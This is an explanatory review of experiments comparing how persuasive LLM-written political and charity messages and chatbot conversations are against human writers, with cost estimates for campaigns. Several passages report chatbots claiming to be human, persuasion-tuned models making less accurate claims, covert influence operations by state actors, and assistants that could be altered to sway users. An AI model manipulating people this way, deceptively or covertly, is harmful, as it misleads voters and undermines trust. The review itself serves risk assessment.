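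The best recent test of short texts is *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), in which GPT-4.5 and human writers composed social media posts of at most 280 characters for cancer charities. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students with training in behavioural science. The average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus, and the average human post received 12.7% (P = 0.014). In the second experiment, 164 lay writers addressed people like themselves and competed for prizes. The averages were 13.3% for GPT-4.5 and 10.5% for the human writers (P = 0.004).

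These leads are small, but the experiments used hundreds of posts and measured what people did with small amounts of real money. Tailoring again had mixed results. Posts matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised more than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Caffier and colleagues note that they did not test professional fundraisers. A charity appeal also doesn't face the partisan resistance that a message about deportations does.

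One recent study found no effect. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave participants texts by GPT-4 on ten political issues, personalized to each reader. These changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). The study had 835 participants in five groups, so a small effect in either direction is still possible. It used the same model as most of the earlier work, and is better evidence that results vary than evidence about current systems.

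### How strong is the evidence about experts?

The table lists the studies that compared LLMs directly with human writers, along with the number of human texts in each.

| Study | LLM | Human writers | Human texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, smoking ban | GPT-3 | Lay people, with a prize | 50 | No clear difference |
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Covert propagandists | 6 | LLM slightly behind, level after light editing |
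| Tsakiris and coauthors | GPT-4 | Democratic consultants | 18 | LLM ahead on right-leaning positions, about level on left-leaning ones |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, model size | 24 models | Researchers | 10 | No model clearly ahead |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4.5 | Lay people, with a prize | 327 | LLM slightly ahead |

LLMs and humans were roughly equally persuasive across different models, topics and research teams, which makes this the most dependable finding here. LLMs did about as well as people who volunteered their own opinions, professional propagandists, and Democratic consultants arguing for their own side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters in live debate, but that coached debaters matched it when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. That fits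 the single-message results, since humans and LLMs mostly wrote to similar lengths in those experiments.

There is much less evidence that language models are more persuasive than political professionals. In these comparisons of single messages, it comes only from the nine texts in which Democratic consultants argued for right-leaning positions.

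## How was the study cited, and what has research on conversations and campaigns added?

Researchers mostly cite the consultant experiment for its comparison with experts, and they have worded that result in different ways. Hackenburg himself gave the boldest version in June 2024, when he and Margetts wrote that early research suggested LLMs could draft "more persuasive public communications than actual government agencies and political communication experts". For the claim about experts, they cited the December 2023 preprint of the consultant experiment. In March 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues cited the same preprint in their study of model size for the weaker claim that LLMs can argue as persuasively as lay people and "perhaps even political communication experts".

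The later wording is only a hedged claim of parity. It fits the results better, since GPT-4 had a clear lead only on positions that the eight Democratic consultants probably opposed.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field since extended to October 2025, gives the fullest account of the study by researchers outside the group. It describes GPT-4's messages as about as persuasive as the consultants' and often more effective on right-leaning issues. That is accurate, but it omits the most likely explanation for the result on right-leaning issues, which is the consultants' own politics. The survey also cites the experiment as evidence that matching a message to the reader's party brings no consistent benefit.

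In their 2026 study of newer models, Chen and colleagues list the experiment among those that used older models. They also cite it for the concern that AI-generated political content may amplify polarization. The experiment only weakly supports that concern, because it was designed to measure how far messages shift opinion, not whether they drive the parties apart.

The paper's citation count is uncertain. The survey platform Prolific lists 35 citations but gives no date and names no index. Some reader comments on the same page describe results that the paper doesn't contain, so the figure is hard to trust.

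### A meta-analysis without the consultants

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. LLMs led by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (P = 0.530), with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a divisive issue, that interval would run from about 1.4 points behind humans to 2.8 points ahead.

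The consultant experiment is not among the seven. Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases up to May 2025 for English-language papers that appeared after December 2022. A study had to compare LLM and human persuaders directly, use independent groups of participants or messages, measure a persuasive effect, and report enough statistics to calculate a standardized difference. Of the 49 papers they read in full, they rejected 38 for their methods and four for missing data.

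The 12 estimates behind the average differ a lot, and about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between studies, not chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the variation could be explained by the LLM used, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None of these factors was significant alone, but all three were in a statistical model that combined them. In that model, results for single messages were much less favourable to LLMs than results for conversations.

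The consultant experiment gives a reason to distrust that combined model. Its baseline is a conversation with GPT-4 about health, where the LLM leads by 0.442 standard deviations. Adjusting for a single message and a political subject gives

0.442 − 0.494 − 0.221 = −0.273,

which means that a single political message by GPT-4 should do clearly worse than one by a human. None of the seven studies tested this combination. The consultant experiment did, and GPT-4 was level or ahead. The combined model also implies that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that they may have overfitted the data, since they estimated six coefficients from 12 results.

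### From messages to conversations

In a conversation, an LLM can answer the reader's own objections, which a static message can't do. The largest study of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which covered 76,977 participants, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents the study as its own.

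Conversations with GPT-4o were about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was about 52% for GPT-4.5. Experiments with single messages, including the one with consultants, therefore understate how persuasive an LLM can be in conversation with a willing listener. They may still reflect the effect of emails and social media posts, which most people read without replying.

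The *Science* study also compared ways of making LLMs more persuasive. Post-training, here further training of a finished model for persuasion, raised the effect by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. Personalization and larger models helped less, in line with the studies of single messages. Instructions can therefore make a difference, even though partisan role-play had only a weak effect in 2023. Telling GPT-4 whom to imitate may have been a poor instruction.

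The most effective prompt told the model to rely on information. It beat a plain request to persuade by 2.26 points, but the advantage has not carried over to every newer model. Chen and colleagues reused the prompt in experiments in August and November 2025 and found no overall benefit. With GPT-5, the plain prompt shifted the percentage of people who supported a policy by 20.4 percentage points, while the information prompt shifted it by only 11.0. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the information prompt did slightly better, at 20.3 against 17.4. A campaign would have to test its prompts again with each new model.

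Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model may simply make more mistakes when it has to produce many facts.

### Are LLMs better than people in conversation?

Several experiments have compared LLMs with human persuaders in conversation, and the LLMs were often more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts it did about as well as a human, and human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the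 same information.

This benefit from personalization is larger than most other studies have found. A debater can use personal information to choose its next reply, whereas someone writing a static message has to guess in advance which argument will work. But the *Science* study also used conversations and found only a small benefit, so the conversational format can't be the whole explanation.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed humans who earned a bonus for success. A later revision added an experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, which persuaded people more often than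 the humans did only when it argued for wrong answers. Persuading people about quiz answers is very different from persuading them about politics, though, because they have much more reason to defend their views on deportations than a guess about a fact.

Voters' views of candidates are a harder test of persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had LLMs argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. According to Noels and colleagues, part of the effect lasted more than a month. The experiments had no human persuaders, and Lin's team compared their results with those of earlier studies of political advertisements,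 which had different participants and settings.

Two studies that tested chatbots against real advertising or similar videos offer the most useful comparison for campaigns. In the first experiment of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 5,198 Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained his support for the policy.

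The chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349 (P = 0.601 for the difference). Five weeks later the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, so more than half of each remained. In a second experiment with shorter campaign advertisements, a newer Claude model was again no more persuasive than the humans.

The first experiment also tested a kind of impersonation by having half of the chatbots say they were human and half say they were AI. This made no difference to their persuasiveness immediately afterwards (0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033). An operator therefore gains little persuasive power from hiding that a chatbot is an AI, at least among people who have agreed to take part in a survey. This agrees with the weak effect of role-play, although claiming to be human is a much less specific disguise than posing as a fellow partisan.

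By August 2025, chatbots and humans were no longer tied. In the first experiment of their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's 43-second video. The chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the human advocate. The 5.9 figure comes from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had left the video blank.

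These are large leads, but the conversations took more of people's attention than the advertisement did. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, in conversations that could last more than eight minutes. A campaign that held a voter's attention that long might also do better than a 43-second video. The result is good evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive than an advertisement once someone is talking to it, and weaker evidence that it is more persuasive than a human canvasser.

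### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

The hard part of campaigning with a chatbot is getting voters to talk to it. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second step, because they pay people to read or listen. In a simulation that included the cost of reaching voters, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

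A simple formula shows where the money goes:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one completed conversation ÷ share of people it persuades.

In the first of the 2025 experiments, the chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter works out to roughly $6 to $10 per conversation. Almost all of this would be spent on finding the voter, since generating a few hundred words costs very little. If a newer model persuaded 20.3% instead, the same spending per conversation would bring the cost per persuaded voter down to about $31 to $47. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that longer conversations are no harder to obtain and that the effect lasts, neither of which the 2026 study tested.

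Despite the lower price, the researchers concluded in 2025 that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat. A campaign with enough money can buy more television advertising, but it can't easily get people to have a million conversations with a chatbot. The researchers expected this to change as more people used chatbots.

Cheap writing matters less than it seems to for static messages, which the consultant experiment studied. If a consultant charges $5,000 for a message that goes to a million voters, the writing costs half a cent per voter, so replacing the consultant with an LLM saves almost nothing on each one. The saving becomes important when a campaign wants thousands of different messages for small groups, but the gain in persuasion from such microtargeting has been small. Cheap text is most useful to people who publish in volume or who couldn't have paid the $5,000.

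### Have campaigns adopted LLMs?

Hackenburg and his coauthors suggested in 2023 that their results might foreshadow widespread adoption of language models by campaigns. The evidence of adoption is thin. Hölbling and colleagues write that political campaigns have experimented with AI-generated messages to mobilize voters or improve their style. That is much less than replacing consultants, though a party could use an LLM for every first draft without outsiders noticing.

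The evidence of covert use is clearer. OpenAI has confirmed that several state actors used its models to build and run influence operations, as Hackenburg and colleagues noted in the model-size study. In one documented case, the fake news site DC Weekly switched to an OpenAI model in 2023. This evidence does not show that the operations changed many people's minds.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who consider fears about AI and elections overblown, argue that the main difficulty in persuasion is reaching people, not writing text. Voters already see far more political content than they can read, and adding more doesn't give them more time or make them pay attention. The cost estimates support this, since nearly all the expense of a chatbot campaign comes from getting people to take part.

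The argument applies best to newcomers with no audience. An established party already has mailing lists, volunteers and an advertising budget, so a more persuasive message would improve every contact it was going to make anyway. But the evidence that language models have an advantage over professional writers is weakest for such a party, because it can hire writers who believe in its positions.

A better reply is that people now go to chatbots on their own. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbot services in March 2025, and use has grown since. Whoever controls a popular assistant doesn't have to pay $6 to $10 for a conversation, because users start it themselves. In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could exploit people's reliance on them for political information.

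This reply answers Simon and Altay's point about reach, but it changes who the danger comes from. A campaign can't make someone else's assistant argue for its candidate, though the company that trains the assistant could, as could a government with power over the company or an intruder who altered the model. The experiments show that such an assistant could probably persuade people. However, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results don't show how often ordinary assistants sway users who only ask for information.
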